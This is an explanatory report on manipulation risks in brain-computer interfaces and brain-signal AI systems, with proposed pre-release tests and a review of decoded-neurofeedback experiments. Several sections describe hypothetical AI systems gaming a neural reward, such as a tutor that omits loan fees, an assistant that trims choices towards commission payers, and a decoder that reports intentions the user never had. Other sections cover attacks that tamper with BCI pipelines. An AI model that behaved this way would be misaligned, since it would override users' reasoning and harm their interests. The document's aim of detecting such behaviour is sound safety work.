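# Manipulation by AI systems that act on brain signals, and how to test for it before release

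## Brain-reading AI systems and what counts as manipulation

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measurements of brain or nerve activity, called neural signals, into commands or information for a computer. Its main medical use is to help people with severe paralysis communicate and operate devices. One AI model estimates from the signals what the user wants or what state the user is in. A second model may then use the estimate to determine, for example, how to complete a sentence or when to simplify a lesson.

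A brain-reading AI system measures a person's state and also chooses part of what the person experiences next, so it is well placed to influence that person. This influence is often welcome, and in many devices it is the purpose. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason about a choice. Researchers have built tests for manipulation by chatbots, and doctors have long run trials of medical implants, but as of late 2026 there appears to be no established test for manipulation by AI systems that act on brain signals.

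### From sensor to action and back

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a brain-computer interface into five stages: recording, cleaning the signal, extracting features, decoding, and action with feedback. One such interface uses the Stentrode, a small mesh tube carrying electrodes, made by the company Synchron. A doctor passes it up through the jugular vein and opens it inside a large vein next to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that issues movement commands.

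When a paralysed user tries to move, the electrodes pick up the electrical activity that accompanies the attempt. A wire called a lead carries the signal to electronics inside the body, which pass it to a computer outside. Software filters out noise and reduces the rest to a few informative numbers, such as the strength of the signal in one frequency band. The decoder is a model that uses a neural signal to estimate what the user intends, perceives or feels. Here it turns the numbers into a command such as "select". Engineers train a decoder on examples whose meaning they already know, such as recordings made while the user attempts a movement on cue.

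The computer then carries out the command. The user sees the result and responds, and the electrodes record the next signal. With practice, users learn to produce brain activity that the decoder can interpret more reliably. When the system also reads the user's response and adjusts its next action to it, the two form a closed loop.

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026), a review of systems that stimulate the nervous system, separates decoding, which estimates the brain's present state, from control, which is the rule for how to respond. The rule can be as simple as "stimulate when this rhythm passes a threshold", or it can adjust the output continuously. The distinction matters for judging manipulation because a perfectly accurate decoder can feed a control rule that serves someone other than the user. The medical loops listed in the review respond in roughly 50 to 600 milliseconds,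 too fast for a person to approve each action.

According to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's recent troubles, Synchron brought in OpenAI's language models in 2024 to suggest replies to messages, so the user picks a suggestion instead of spelling out each word. This saves a great deal of effort, but it also shifts much of the authorship to the model. If the screen offers four replies, the user's selection carries at most two bits of information, and the model has written every word of the message sent.

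### What each signal can tell

Douglas Weber, an engineer and neuroscientist interviewed for Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, compares recording neural activity to picking up a conversation between two people in a packed stadium. How much a microphone picks up depends heavily on where it is. Electroencephalography (EEG) records from the scalp, and implanted electrodes record from much closer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to track changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Electromyography (EMG) at the wrist records the electrical activity of forearm muscles.

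These systems do not give access to arbitrary thoughts. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) stress that decoding mental content still depends on the user's cooperation and on long training. Their example is a decoder trained on hours of fMRI data, which produces a paraphrase of the words a person has in mind rather than a word-for-word transcript.

| Signal | What it can tell | What it cannot tell | Described by |
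|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | The timing of brain rhythms; sleep stages; rough levels of focus or stress | The exact source of the activity, or detailed thoughts; muscle movement and outside noise easily disturb it | Chen and colleagues; Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| fMRI | Activity across the whole brain; with long training, the gist of some language | Rapid changes, or anything that happens away from the scanner | Lu and Miao; Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
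| Implanted electrodes | Detailed local activity, down to single neurons for some devices; attempted movement | Activity far from the electrodes; the signal can also degrade as tissue reacts to the implant | Lu and Miao; Chen and colleagues |
| Wrist EMG | Commands that reach the forearm muscles, including very slight ones | Brain activity itself, so mood or perception only by inference | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |

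Implants differ in how well they record brain signals. *Decoding Saccadic Eye Movements from Brain Signals Using an Endovascular Neural Interface* (2025) rates the Stentrode's signal as comparable to that of electrode arrays placed over the brain's surface, while Huxiu notes that recording through the wall of a vein yields less than recording with electrodes inside the brain tissue. Position also matters. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) explains that a Stentrode covering more of the primary motor cortex tends to record stronger movement signals.

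Signals also vary between people and drift over time, so a decoder that worked last month may need recalibration. Chen and colleagues estimate that 15 to 30 percent of users never gain reliable control, even after extensive training. Testers therefore have to expect many errors that involve no manipulation. A wrong word on the screen may come from a noisy signal, so a single instance is very weak evidence that the system is steering its user.

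### How a brain foundation model learns

Engineers used to train a decoder for one task on one dataset. A brain foundation model is instead a large model pretrained on many people's brain recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. Pretraining needs no labels. Software cuts a recording into pieces, hides some, and has the model predict them from the rest. It then compares the prediction with the real signal, commonly by averaging the squared differences, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model has captured regularities such as which rhythms occur together and how activity at one site relates to activity at another. A fairly small set of labelled examples is then enough to adapt it to a task such as classifying sleep stages.

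BrainLM, one of the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, learned in this way from 6,700 hours of fMRI recordings. BENDR applies a similar idea to stretches of EEG. A larger model, BrainWave, learned from more than 40,000 hours of EEG and recordings from inside the skull. NeuroLM converts EEG into tokens, the units that a language model processes, so a single model can handle brain signals and text together.

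Pretraining a model to fill in hidden pieces of a recording doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. Influence becomes possible later, when developers connect the model to a control rule and choose what that rule should achieve. Pretraining does affect how much information the rule can use. Researchers have used BrainLM to predict age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, so a general model adapted for one narrow purpose may still carry information relevant to others.

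### Three systems and their status in late 2026

Synchron announced such a model, Chiral, in March 2025. Synchron (2025) set out a roadmap with three steps: faster decoding of intended movement, training in simulated homes so that the system can take context into account, and a model pretrained on de-identified recordings from users. The company had 20 patient-years of experience with the implant at that point, which counts time spent living with the device, not hours of usable data. In its demonstration, a man with the motor neurone disease ALS controlled lights, music and appliances through an Apple headset, using his eyes to navigate and the implant to operate the controls.

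Accounts of Chiral's progress conflict. A company description published by NRFC, an Australian state investment fund, describes the implant as "now powered by Chiral AI". In December 2026, Huxiu still described Chiral as a roadmap whose publication does not mean a mature model is ready for clinical use. Huxiu's account is more specific and fits the limited data available. Anyone testing the device would need Synchron to state exactly which decoder it runs.

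The implant remains experimental. Ten people had received the first version by 2025. Clinical Trials Finder's *Functional Outcomes and Control Using Synchron BCI* lists a further Australian trial with ten planned participants and a start date of 22 May 2026. MND Australia's *What is FOCUS-AUS?* gives the trial's aims as recording device-related harms and finding out whether the implant restores independent control of digital devices. Neither aim covers how suggested replies influence what users say. News emerged in November 2026 that Synchron had paused enrolment for the second version in the United States, Australia and Canada because of a problem with the internal lead's performance. Huxiu reports that the company had found no safety hazard and that the US regulator had not asked for the pause.

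NeuroChat is a tutor that combines a language model with an EEG-based estimate of the learner's engagement. It computes engagement from the power of the alpha, beta and theta brain rhythms, and changes the difficulty of the material as the estimate rises or falls. Chen and colleagues presented it in 2025 as a research example, and it is best treated as a prototype.

Sleep headbands had already reached consumers by then. Bhattacharjee and colleagues name two, the Elemind headband and the FRENZ Brainband, both of which had product pages in July 2025. The headband monitors EEG while the wearer is in bed and plays sound in response to change the brain activity it measures. Of the three examples, it has the simplest output and is the only one designed to alter the wearer's level of consciousness.

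### Systems that read and systems that also stimulate

The Stentrode and NeuroChat only read brain signals, so they affect the user only through a screen or another device. Stimulating systems act on the nervous system directly, usually with electric current. One approved epilepsy implant detects the pattern that precedes a seizure and delivers brief pulses to interrupt it. Lu and Miao report a median reduction in seizures of 82 percent after three years among 324 patients. There is far less evidence for closed-loop control of mood. Their entry for treatment-resistant depression is based on one patient, who went into remission.

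Some implants now both read brain signals and stimulate the brain. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient controlled a computer with an implant from the company Cortec that had been delivering stimulation to help restore movement. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, treats stimulation as an exposure on top of the risks of the device itself. Testers can assess manipulation in the same way, starting with what the system reads and shows, then adding any stimulation it delivers.

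The headband falls between the two groups. It sends no current into the brain, but its sound is meant to change brain activity, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues class it as neuromodulation. NeuroChat also forms a closed loop, though it acts on the learner only through text. A label such as "read-only" therefore describes the hardware, not how much influence the system has.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

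*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of chatbots, uses persuasion as the broad category for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to examine them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. Nudging changes how options are arranged, while coercion forcibly restricts the options.

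Suppose the maker of a sleep headband wants a wearer to renew a paid plan. Showing a month of accurate sleep data next to the price is rational persuasion. Listing the yearly plan first is a nudge. Disabling a device the wearer already owns until they pay is coercion, and reporting worse sleep than the EEG measured is deception. Waiting until the EEG shows that the wearer is drowsy before asking for a decision is manipulation, even if every word of the offer is true, because it exploits a moment when the wearer is less able to think the offer over.

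Akbulut and colleagues include deliberateness in their definition, which is awkward for trained systems. A model rewarded for renewals might learn by trial and error to offer them when users are drowsy, without any developer having planned it, and testers cannot measure intention directly. For testing, it is more practical to ask how the influence works, whether or not anyone intended it. This makes the definition wider, so it needs a limit. For example, a sleep headband weakens its wearer's reasoning every night by helping them fall asleep, but that alone is not manipulation, since the wearer asked for it and no other decision depends on it.

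Manipulation can harm a person through its process or its outcome. Process harm is the failure to respect a person's ability to deliberate, and Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests. A drowsy wearer who refuses the offer has suffered only process harm, and the same is true of one who accepts and turns out to benefit from the plan.

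Whether manipulation is defined by its process or its outcome affects what a test has to find. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Testing for outcomes alone would miss a system that regularly tries to manipulate people but has so far failed, while testing only the process would not show how much harm the attempts do.

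### Why helpful adaptation can look the same

Suppose a student is using an EEG tutor like NeuroChat to learn about consumer loans. During a passage on late-payment fees, the tutor's estimate of the student's engagement falls. The tutor stops the passage and gives a short, lively example about buying a car with a loan, and engagement recovers.

This may be good teaching. Suppose the developers built the tutor to improve results on a later quiz. The passage was too dense, so the tutor returns to the fees ten minutes later and explains them in plainer words.

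Now suppose the tutor was trained to increase the engagement estimate itself. A score decoded from neural signals is a neural reward when the system is set up to increase it. Students tend to lose interest when the text turns to fees, so the tutor has learned to leave fees out. The student never gets the chance to weigh the drawbacks of borrowing and finishes the course with a better opinion of it than the facts support. A lender could have paid for this result, but it can also happen without anyone intending it.

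A reviewer who reads the transcript up to the car example would find the same words in both cases. The student could not tell the difference either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who propose legal duties of loyalty for such systems, point out that users cannot observe how a system interprets their neural signals. Here, the student does not know that the tutor dropped the fees from the lesson because an EEG score dipped. To tell the two tutors apart, a tester would have to find out what each was rewarded for in training and follow the whole course to see whether the tutor ever returns to the fees.

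## Listing the ways a system could manipulate its user

The two tutors are easy to compare once someone suspects that one of them is leaving out the fees. A tester usually starts without that suspicion, so the first step is to list the ways the system could steer its user, describing each in enough detail to suggest a test.

Testers can list the possible manipulations by following the signal around the loop, from what the user sees, through the recording and the decoder, to the system's next action. At each point, they ask what could go wrong or what someone could change, and who would benefit. Each entry records the steps in order, who gains, and what the user would notice. Sometimes nobody gains, because the system has only become better at raising a metric that its developers chose badly.

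There appears to be no standard list of ways these systems could manipulate their users. The six routes below come from researchers' proposals, thought experiments and a few laboratory results, so the list does not indicate how common each one is.

### Why users cannot check how their signals were read

A keyboard user sees at once if the wrong letter appears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that BCI users lack this check, because the decoder produces a probabilistic estimate and the user has no second reading to compare with it. The system may also act too fast for the user to object, and it may draw on signals the user never meant to send, such as a passing emotional response.

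This argument is too strong for deliberate commands, because a user who tries to close a hand and sees it open knows that something went wrong. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) whose implant moves his hand by stimulating the muscles. His ratings of how much control he felt varied with signals in his motor cortex that reflected whether the feedback matched the movement he intended.

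Users can't easily check a system's estimate of their engagement or stress, because they don't experience these as numbers and the system may never display its estimate. Suggested sentences are easier to check, since the user can read and reject them, but the user may accept one that is only close to what they meant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that people may explain a steered choice to themselves as their own, which psychologists call choice blindness. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of safety, and testers need to compare the recordings, the decoder's estimates and the resulting actions.

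### Showing stimuli to provoke revealing responses

A system that controls a screen can produce the events that the brain responds to. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) defines a cognitive probe as a change that a computer makes, or takes advantage of, to learn from the user's brain response. The system shows an item and records the response. It repeats this with other items and in other circumstances until it can tell which differences in the response were caused by the items. It then stores the result in a model of the user, which it can use to choose more informative probes.

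Researchers have already used simple probes, with a computer playing sounds while a person works and estimating the person's workload from the brain's responses. A system can also hide probes in events that the user expects anyway. In one of Krol and Zander's examples, a computer learns which notifications raise an operator's workload and holds them back at busy moments. In a more speculative one, an electronic book works out which character a reader likes best and rewrites later passages to change the reader's experience.

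A shopping app could use the same method to place brands and prices throughout a page and learn from the user's brain responses which ones excite or worry them. The resulting profile benefits whoever holds it, whether a retailer or, in the case that concerns Krol and Zander, an employer. The page would look ordinary to the user, who might be unable to suppress the responses even after learning about the probes.

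Probing on its own only collects information. It becomes manipulation when the system uses that information to get around the person's reasoning. Probing belongs on the list because it takes away the person's option of keeping quiet, and because the system can use what it learns in the other routes to manipulation.

Equipment for probing outside the laboratory is developing. Krol is now research director of Zander Labs, which works on BCIs that read a user's state without deliberate commands. According to the NAT26 conference programme (2026), the company's four-year project has finished its first phase, which focused on data collection, plug-and-play decoders and mobile hardware.

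### Fitting a message to a decoded state

A system can estimate whether the user is tired, stressed or distracted, and apply a control rule to that estimate to set when it speaks or what it says. It then records the user's response and adjusts the next message.

Adapting to a user's mental state is often useful. *Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval Challenges and Opportunities* (2025) proposes search systems that choose when and how to deliver information according to the user's cognitive state. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, imagine a training program that simplifies a task or offers a metaphor suited to the user's interests when their attention fades. They also warn that the program could favour short-term comfort over the effort that learning requires.

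Suppose someone wearing an EEG headset is comparing ten insurance policies. The decoder registers a high mental workload, and the assistant cuts the list to three. This helps if those three policies suit the user best. If they are instead the three that pay the assistant's owner a commission, the owner profits from a moment when the user is least able to ask about the other seven. The user would notice a shorter list and probably feel relieved. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, similarly notes that users may experience steering in general simply as personalised or helpful advice.

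A tester can check for this by sending the same request many times and changing only the decoded state. The responses should differ somewhat, because the product is meant to adapt to that state. A difference that consistently favours someone other than the user is a warning sign.

### Reporting an intention the user did not have

A language model that speaks for a user can say things the user did not mean. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov divide this process into stages. The decoder first reduces a rich and often mixed state of mind to a simple label such as "yes", "no" or "negative". The language model then interprets the label using context, patterns from its training data and a tendency towards coherent text. Finally, it produces a polished sentence that may no longer match what the user meant. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no experiment, but testers can inspect the component responsible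 for each stage.

Suppose a carer asks a man who cannot speak whether he wants to go to the day centre, and the decoder detects frustration. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov point out that frustration could mean he needs help, wants to do something else or is in physical discomfort. The language model, which has records of earlier visits, writes, "Yes, but I need a hand getting ready." The carer gets a convenient answer, and the manufacturer can record a quick, fluent exchange. The man can see that the sentence is wrong, but he may let it stand if correcting it would take several minutes.

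Missing data makes the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect brain foundation models to fill in parts of the signal as sensors degrade. This keeps the device working, but at some point it may amount to inventing what the user intended.

Noisy signals cause many innocent mistakes, so testers should check the direction of the errors. If they lean towards agreement, or towards whatever the manufacturer sells, the system is influencing the outcome even if nobody designed it to.

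### The robotic arm that moves too soon

Bhattacharjee and colleagues work through a harder case, a future robotic arm for a person with tetraplegia. Its decoder reads the user's deliberate intention to reach for an object. It also reads weaker preparatory activity that occurs in the premotor areas, which help plan movement, before the user is aware of intending anything. This early activity contains information about the coming movement that could help the arm move more smoothly and precisely.

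Suppose a user of a brain-controlled arm has a glass of water and a phone in front of them. Their preparatory brain activity favours the glass, the decoder's estimate passes a threshold, and the arm reaches for the glass. The user had not yet decided and might have chosen the phone, but drinks because the arm has brought the water. The log records a fast, successful reach. If the developers retrain the system on its logs, it may learn to move on even weaker evidence.

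The example contains both faults that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe. The arm starts before the user has committed to the movement, and over time it drifts towards the patterns that give the best performance figures. The developer gains a better speed record. A third party could also gain if the threshold were lower for a sponsored drink than for tap water. The user would notice that the arm seems to anticipate every wish, and might well like it.

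The proposed remedy is a guardian model, a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's interests. Preparatory brain activity could make the arm more responsive but could not start a movement by itself. The system would also compare its early predictions with what the user deliberately did, and recalibrate if they differed.

The arm is hypothetical, but something similar has happened with a virtual piano. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded single neurons in two people with tetraplegia, using electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movement. One participant, playing the piano through the implant, sometimes felt that "the keys just automatically hit themselves". In an experiment, both participants watched a clock and reported when they felt the urge to move. Neural activity rose hundreds of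 milliseconds before the reported urge, and a standard decoder could trigger a shoulder shrug before it as well. A decoder redesigned around the timing of this activity realigned the output with the felt intention.

Aflalo and colleagues argue that early activity carries out a choice the person has already made, such as the choice to play the tune. They do not conclude that the brain decided before the person did. In another experiment, one participant chose on every trial whether to take part, and when she declined, the movement-related activity was absent or quickly died away. Their argument makes an early movement less worrying when the user has already picked a goal, but it doesn't settle the case of the glass and the phone, where the user is still choosing. When the same participant could pick any of three movements and paused for a long time between them, her neural activity held some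 information about the next movement at least 1.9 seconds ahead.

The length of the head start depends on where the electrodes are. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a man with an implant in the primary motor cortex, the last stage of the cortex before commands leave for the muscles. On average, activity there began within roughly 120 milliseconds of the moment he reported intending to move. Earlier work they cite found that frontal neurons changed their firing up to about 1.5 seconds before that moment. These studies involved one or two people each, so they can't establish a safe limit for other users, but they give testers a reason to ask which brain area a device records from and what signal is allowed to start an action.

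### Raising a neural reward at the user's expense

A system can manipulate its user without a sponsor or an attacker, as the tutor that dropped the late-payment fees did, when its training objective differs from the user's welfare. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) explains how this can happen in a decoder. Training minimises an average loss *L*, such as a measure of how badly the decoder classifies intended movements. The user's welfare *W*(*x*, *a*) depends on the neural signal *x* and the system's output *a*, and it includes things that are harder to measure, such as respect for the user's intent, so reducing *L* does not necessarily increase *W*.

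In one of Bindra's EEG tests, an extra training objective improved the decoder's reconstruction of the signal over time but worsened its reconstruction of the signal's frequencies. That decoder was not influencing anyone, but the same gap between one measure and another becomes dangerous when a system chooses actions and its developers train it on a neural reward.

Developers pick a score for the system to raise, such as the user's level of calm as decoded from brain signals. The system tries different responses, and training makes those that raise the score more likely. Suppose a companion chatbot's users become less calm whenever they mention an unpaid bill. Changing the subject calms them again, so the chatbot learns to do that, and the bill stays unpaid. The users would notice only that the chatbot is pleasant to talk to, and the operator may gain if calmer users renew their subscriptions.

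To detect this kind of manipulation, a tester has to measure something the user cares about, such as whether the bill was paid, and check whether it improves along with the score. Checking the conversation for false statements would reveal nothing. Experiments are needed to find out how readily training produces this behaviour.

### Altering mood or choice by stimulation

A stimulating device can change how a person feels without showing or saying anything. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses a fictional patient, Cora, whose implant treats depression by automatically adjusting stimulation when it detects brain activity associated with low mood. Cora's mood lifts, but she can no longer tell whether a feeling started with her or with the device. Because the implant has no information about where she is, it might treat appropriate sadness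 at a funeral as a symptom.

So far this is a flaw in the treatment. It would become manipulation if the manufacturer asked Cora to extend her contract just after a change in stimulation lifted her mood, or tuned the device to make her rate it highly. The manufacturer would gain, and Cora might notice only that she felt more generous than usual.

What people notice seems to depend on where the brain is stimulated. Discover reports that patients stimulated in the parietal cortex described an inner intention to move and did not sense an outside force. When a different team stimulated the supplementary motor area, another region involved in movement, patients felt strong urges that seemed to go beyond their own will. *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* reports that stronger parietal stimulation produced an illusion of having moved. An artificial intention can therefore feel like one's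 own. However, these experiments concerned simple movements, and an urge to move a hand is very different from a preference for a product.

Richter suggests asking the user before each stimulation, then concedes that this seems impractical when the device acts several times a day. A tester can instead have the same person make comparable decisions with stimulation on and off, without telling them which is which. The comparison should include decisions about the device itself, including consent to keep using it.

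### Tampering by an outsider

An intruder could exploit any of these routes without the manufacturer's knowledge. With access to one stage, the intruder alters the signal, the decoder or the feedback, and the rest of the system works normally on false information. Bindra cites a security survey that sorts attacks by stage: acquisition, processing, transmission, classification and feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add hardware, since modern processors may combine small modules from several suppliers, and a compromised module could copy data or bias the output. The beneficiary might be a thief, a commercial rival or a government. The user might notice a slight loss of accuracy, which ordinary signal drift also causes.

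It is less clear how well an intruder could steer decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that subtle changes to a BCI's feedback can systematically bias its user's decisions without the user noticing. They cite a law journal article and a policy institute's report, which are weak support for a claim about experimental effects.

There is firmer evidence that small changes to the signal can disrupt a decoder. Some developers use a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that if the input changes by at most *ε*, the output changes by at most *Kε*, where *K* is an upper limit on the decoder's sensitivity. Bindra found that this guarantee held for all nine people whose EEG was tested, even while deliberate disturbances cut one decoder's accuracy by 25.7%. The limit was too loose to be useful, because an output can stay well within it and still switch from one command to another.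 Testers should therefore check the commands themselves rather than rely on a certificate.

### Matching the routes to tests

A tester can look for gaps in the list by starting from the effects of manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) groups manipulative chatbot outputs by whether they affect what users believe, how much they interact or what they choose. The tutor that omits late-payment fees could do all three, by improving the student's opinion of loans, prolonging the session and eventually leading the student into debt. A system might also combine routes, such as probing for a user's worries and then timing its messages to them, so testers need to run the complete system as well as its parts.

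Few products will need every test. *Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement of independent advice to the European Commission, warned that these systems could infer hidden mental states and shape thinking through feedback loops, but acknowledged that such capabilities are unevenly developed. Synchron's implant does not stimulate the brain, so its testers can skip the stimulation test and concentrate on the suggested replies. For NeuroChat, the main concerns are messages fitted to a decoded state and any training on the engagement score. A sleep headband needs the stimulation test with sound instead of current. All three products still need to be tested for tampering.

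Bindra has already run robustness tests on EEG decoders, and medical trials already compare results with stimulation on and off. However, using any entry in the table to test for manipulation is still a proposal.

| Route | Test | Result that would point to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking revealing responses | Log every item shown, the response recorded and how the system used it | Items that serve no purpose except to draw out a response, followed by attempts to exploit what it revealed |
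| Fitting messages to a decoded state | Repeat the same request, changing only the decoded state | Facts, options or urgency shift in someone else's favour when the user is tired or upset |
| Reporting an intention the user did not have | Agree messages or movements with the user in advance, and record when the user commits to each | Errors lean in one direction, or the system acts before the user commits |
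| Raising a neural reward | Compare versions trained with and without the neural reward on an outcome the user cares about | The score rises while the outcome stays flat or gets worse |
| Stimulation | Have the same person make comparable decisions with stimulation on and off, without knowing which is which | Choices unrelated to the treatment change with the stimulation |
| Tampering | Let authorised testers attack each stage and check the resulting commands | Commands or feedback change without the system or the user detecting it |

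## Experiments that used brain signals to change what people prefer or do

Researchers have changed how much people like a face by rewarding them for producing certain brain activity, without telling them what the activity meant. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can shift a preference through brain signals. The procedure took several days, including training in a brain scanner, and used photographs that the participants had no strong feelings about.

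Other experiments have read people's preferences from brain signals and acted on those preferences without trying to change them. Testers need to distinguish reading preferences from changing them, because a system can be very good at working out what someone wants without being able to alter it.

### Changing how much people like a face

Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their own brain activity so they can learn to change it. In decoded neurofeedback, the measure comes from a decoder trained to recognise a particular pattern of activity across a brain region. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) used this method to try to make people like certain faces more or less.

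Participants first rated 400 photographs of faces from one to ten. On another day they rated 240 of them again inside an fMRI scanner. The researchers used these recordings to build a decoder for each person, which estimated the person's ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. For the training, they picked 15 faces that the person had rated as neutral, and they set aside another 15 neutral faces for comparison.

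The training took three days. On each trial, the participant saw one of the 15 training faces, tried to influence their own brain activity, and then saw a green disc. The experimenters told participants only to make the disc as large as possible, without saying what it measured, and paid them more for larger discs. For 12 people, chosen at random, the disc grew when the decoder's estimate of how much they liked the face went up, while for another 12 it grew when the estimate went down.

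Twenty minutes after the last session, the first group rated the training faces higher than before and the second group rated them lower. Judging from the test statistics, the average change was about 1.4 standard deviations in the first group and 1.0 in the second, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varied from person to person. These effects are large, but estimates from 12 people are imprecise, and small published experiments tend to overstate their effects.

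Ratings of the comparison faces did not change reliably in either group. Nor did the ratings of six other people who saw the same displays without neurofeedback, although six people are too few to rule out a small change. The stronger evidence is that the two groups moved in opposite directions despite receiving identical instructions.

People whose brain activity moved further in the trained direction changed their ratings more. The correlation was 0.78, or 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference between the groups. On average, a one-point shift in the decoder's estimate went with a shift of about one point in the person's own rating.

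Payment alone is unlikely to explain these results. If people came to like a face because it appeared just before a payment, ratings should have risen in both groups, since they earned about the same. Instead, ratings fell in the second group, which earned more for brain activity associated with disliking the face.

### What the participants noticed

In interviews afterwards, none of the 24 trained participants showed any understanding of what the disc measured. The researchers then explained the experiment and asked each person to guess which group they had been in. The guesses were no better than chance.

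The participants knew they were in an experiment and were trying to control their brain activity, but they did not know what the activity stood for or that it was related to liking a face. A user of a commercial device could easily be in the same position, for instance if a relaxation game awarded points for a brain pattern that the maker never explained.

A monitor that tracked only average brain activity might also have missed the influence on people's preferences. Shibata and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in average activity in the cingulate cortex, even though the pattern of activity within the region had changed. A tester's logs therefore need to include the decoder's output and the rule that turns it into a reward.

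In the neural reward route described earlier, a machine learns to raise a score decoded from the user's brain. Here the person learned to raise the score, and the machine delivered the rewards. A product could combine the two, with software that learns which rewards best train the user.

The experiment's design limits what it implies for products. Each person needed their own decoder, built from a long scanning session, and three days of training then changed their ratings of 15 initially neutral faces. The researchers measured ratings, not purchases or votes, and did so soon after training, so the result does not show how long the change lasts. Current consumer headsets could not simply repeat the procedure, because they use EEG, which is poorly suited to detecting a fine pattern inside the cingulate cortex.

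### Confidence, concepts and categories

*The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* pools five studies, including the one on faces, with more than 60 people and more than 200 hours of scanning in total. It reports that only a few research groups worldwide have been able to run such experiments, which limits who could repeat the work, and that nobody has established how the training works. One plausible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which the brain produces varied activity and gradually repeats whatever earns a reward.

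The other studies in the collection use the same general design for different purposes, such as reducing a learned fear or linking a colour to the orientation of lines. They support the method but do not replicate the result about preferences.

One of these targets, confidence, bears closely on manipulation. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, participants again tried to enlarge a disc, earning up to about 15 US cents a trial. This time the disc's size depended on whether activity in frontal and parietal areas resembled the person's own pattern for high or low confidence. One group trained towards high confidence in the first week and low confidence in the second, and the other did the reverse. The training shifted confidence in both directions without changing accuracy at the task.

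A person who feels more confident without being more accurate has less reason to check their judgement. This could be more useful to a manipulator than making one product seem attractive, because it might weaken resistance to almost any offer. However, the experiment tested confidence in simple visual judgements, and confidence about a contract or a medical decision may change differently.

Two more recent experiments extended the approach to what people perceive and look for. In *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior* (2024), researchers trained people to produce brain patterns like those that occur when they see a real thing, such as a dog. The training affected how participants searched, even though they did not know what the patterns represented. In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain*, researchers used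 feedback from a scanner to create new categories of visual objects without participants' explicit awareness. Afterwards, participants' behaviour was biased for the trained categories but not the control ones.

Critics often argue that the effects of neurofeedback come from expectation, or from bodily changes, such as in breathing, that also alter the fMRI signal. Expectation alone cannot easily explain the results for faces, because participants did not know which way their ratings were supposed to move. Expectation is still a serious concern for neurofeedback in general. Many studies have weak controls, and only a minority find clear effects on thinking or emotion. Testers should therefore not assume that a product affects its users just because it gives them neurofeedback.

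### The claim that altered feedback biases decisions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that altered feedback can bias a BCI user's decisions without the user noticing, a claim the previous section questioned. They cite a 2022 law review article by Thibault Moulin and a 2023 policy report by Harris Eyre and colleagues, neither of which is an experiment.

The face and confidence experiments support the claim better than the works cited for it. In both, feedback from a brain decoder changed a judgement, and the people trained on faces did not know what the feedback was doing. But the feedback was the whole task, rather than a subtle change to a device that people were using for something else, and participants worked at it for days because the researchers paid them to.

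A more cautious claim is that intensive training with feedback based on brain activity can bias some simple judgements without people noticing. Whether an intruder could do the same by slightly altering the feedback from a device such as a communication implant is a separate question. To answer it, testers would need to have people use the working device with normal and altered feedback, without telling them which was which, and compare their decisions.

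### Faces generated from brain responses

A system that cannot change someone's taste may still cater to it precisely. Michiel Spapé and colleagues tested this with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that builds each face from a list of numbers. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, 30 volunteers viewed hundreds of generated faces one at a time and focused on the ones they found attractive while EEG recorded their responses.

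Software learned to recognise each volunteer's brain response to faces they found attractive. It then used those responses to choose a new set of numbers for the generator, which produced a portrait that the volunteer had never seen but was expected to like. The volunteers later judged the new portraits alongside matched control images, and neither they nor the people running the test knew which were which. The new portraits matched the volunteers' preferences with over 80 percent accuracy.

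The volunteers did not have to press a button or explain their taste, which is often hard to put into words, but they did have to cooperate by concentrating on the faces they liked. The result therefore does not show that a headset could extract the same information from someone who was reading the news or trying to hide their preferences.

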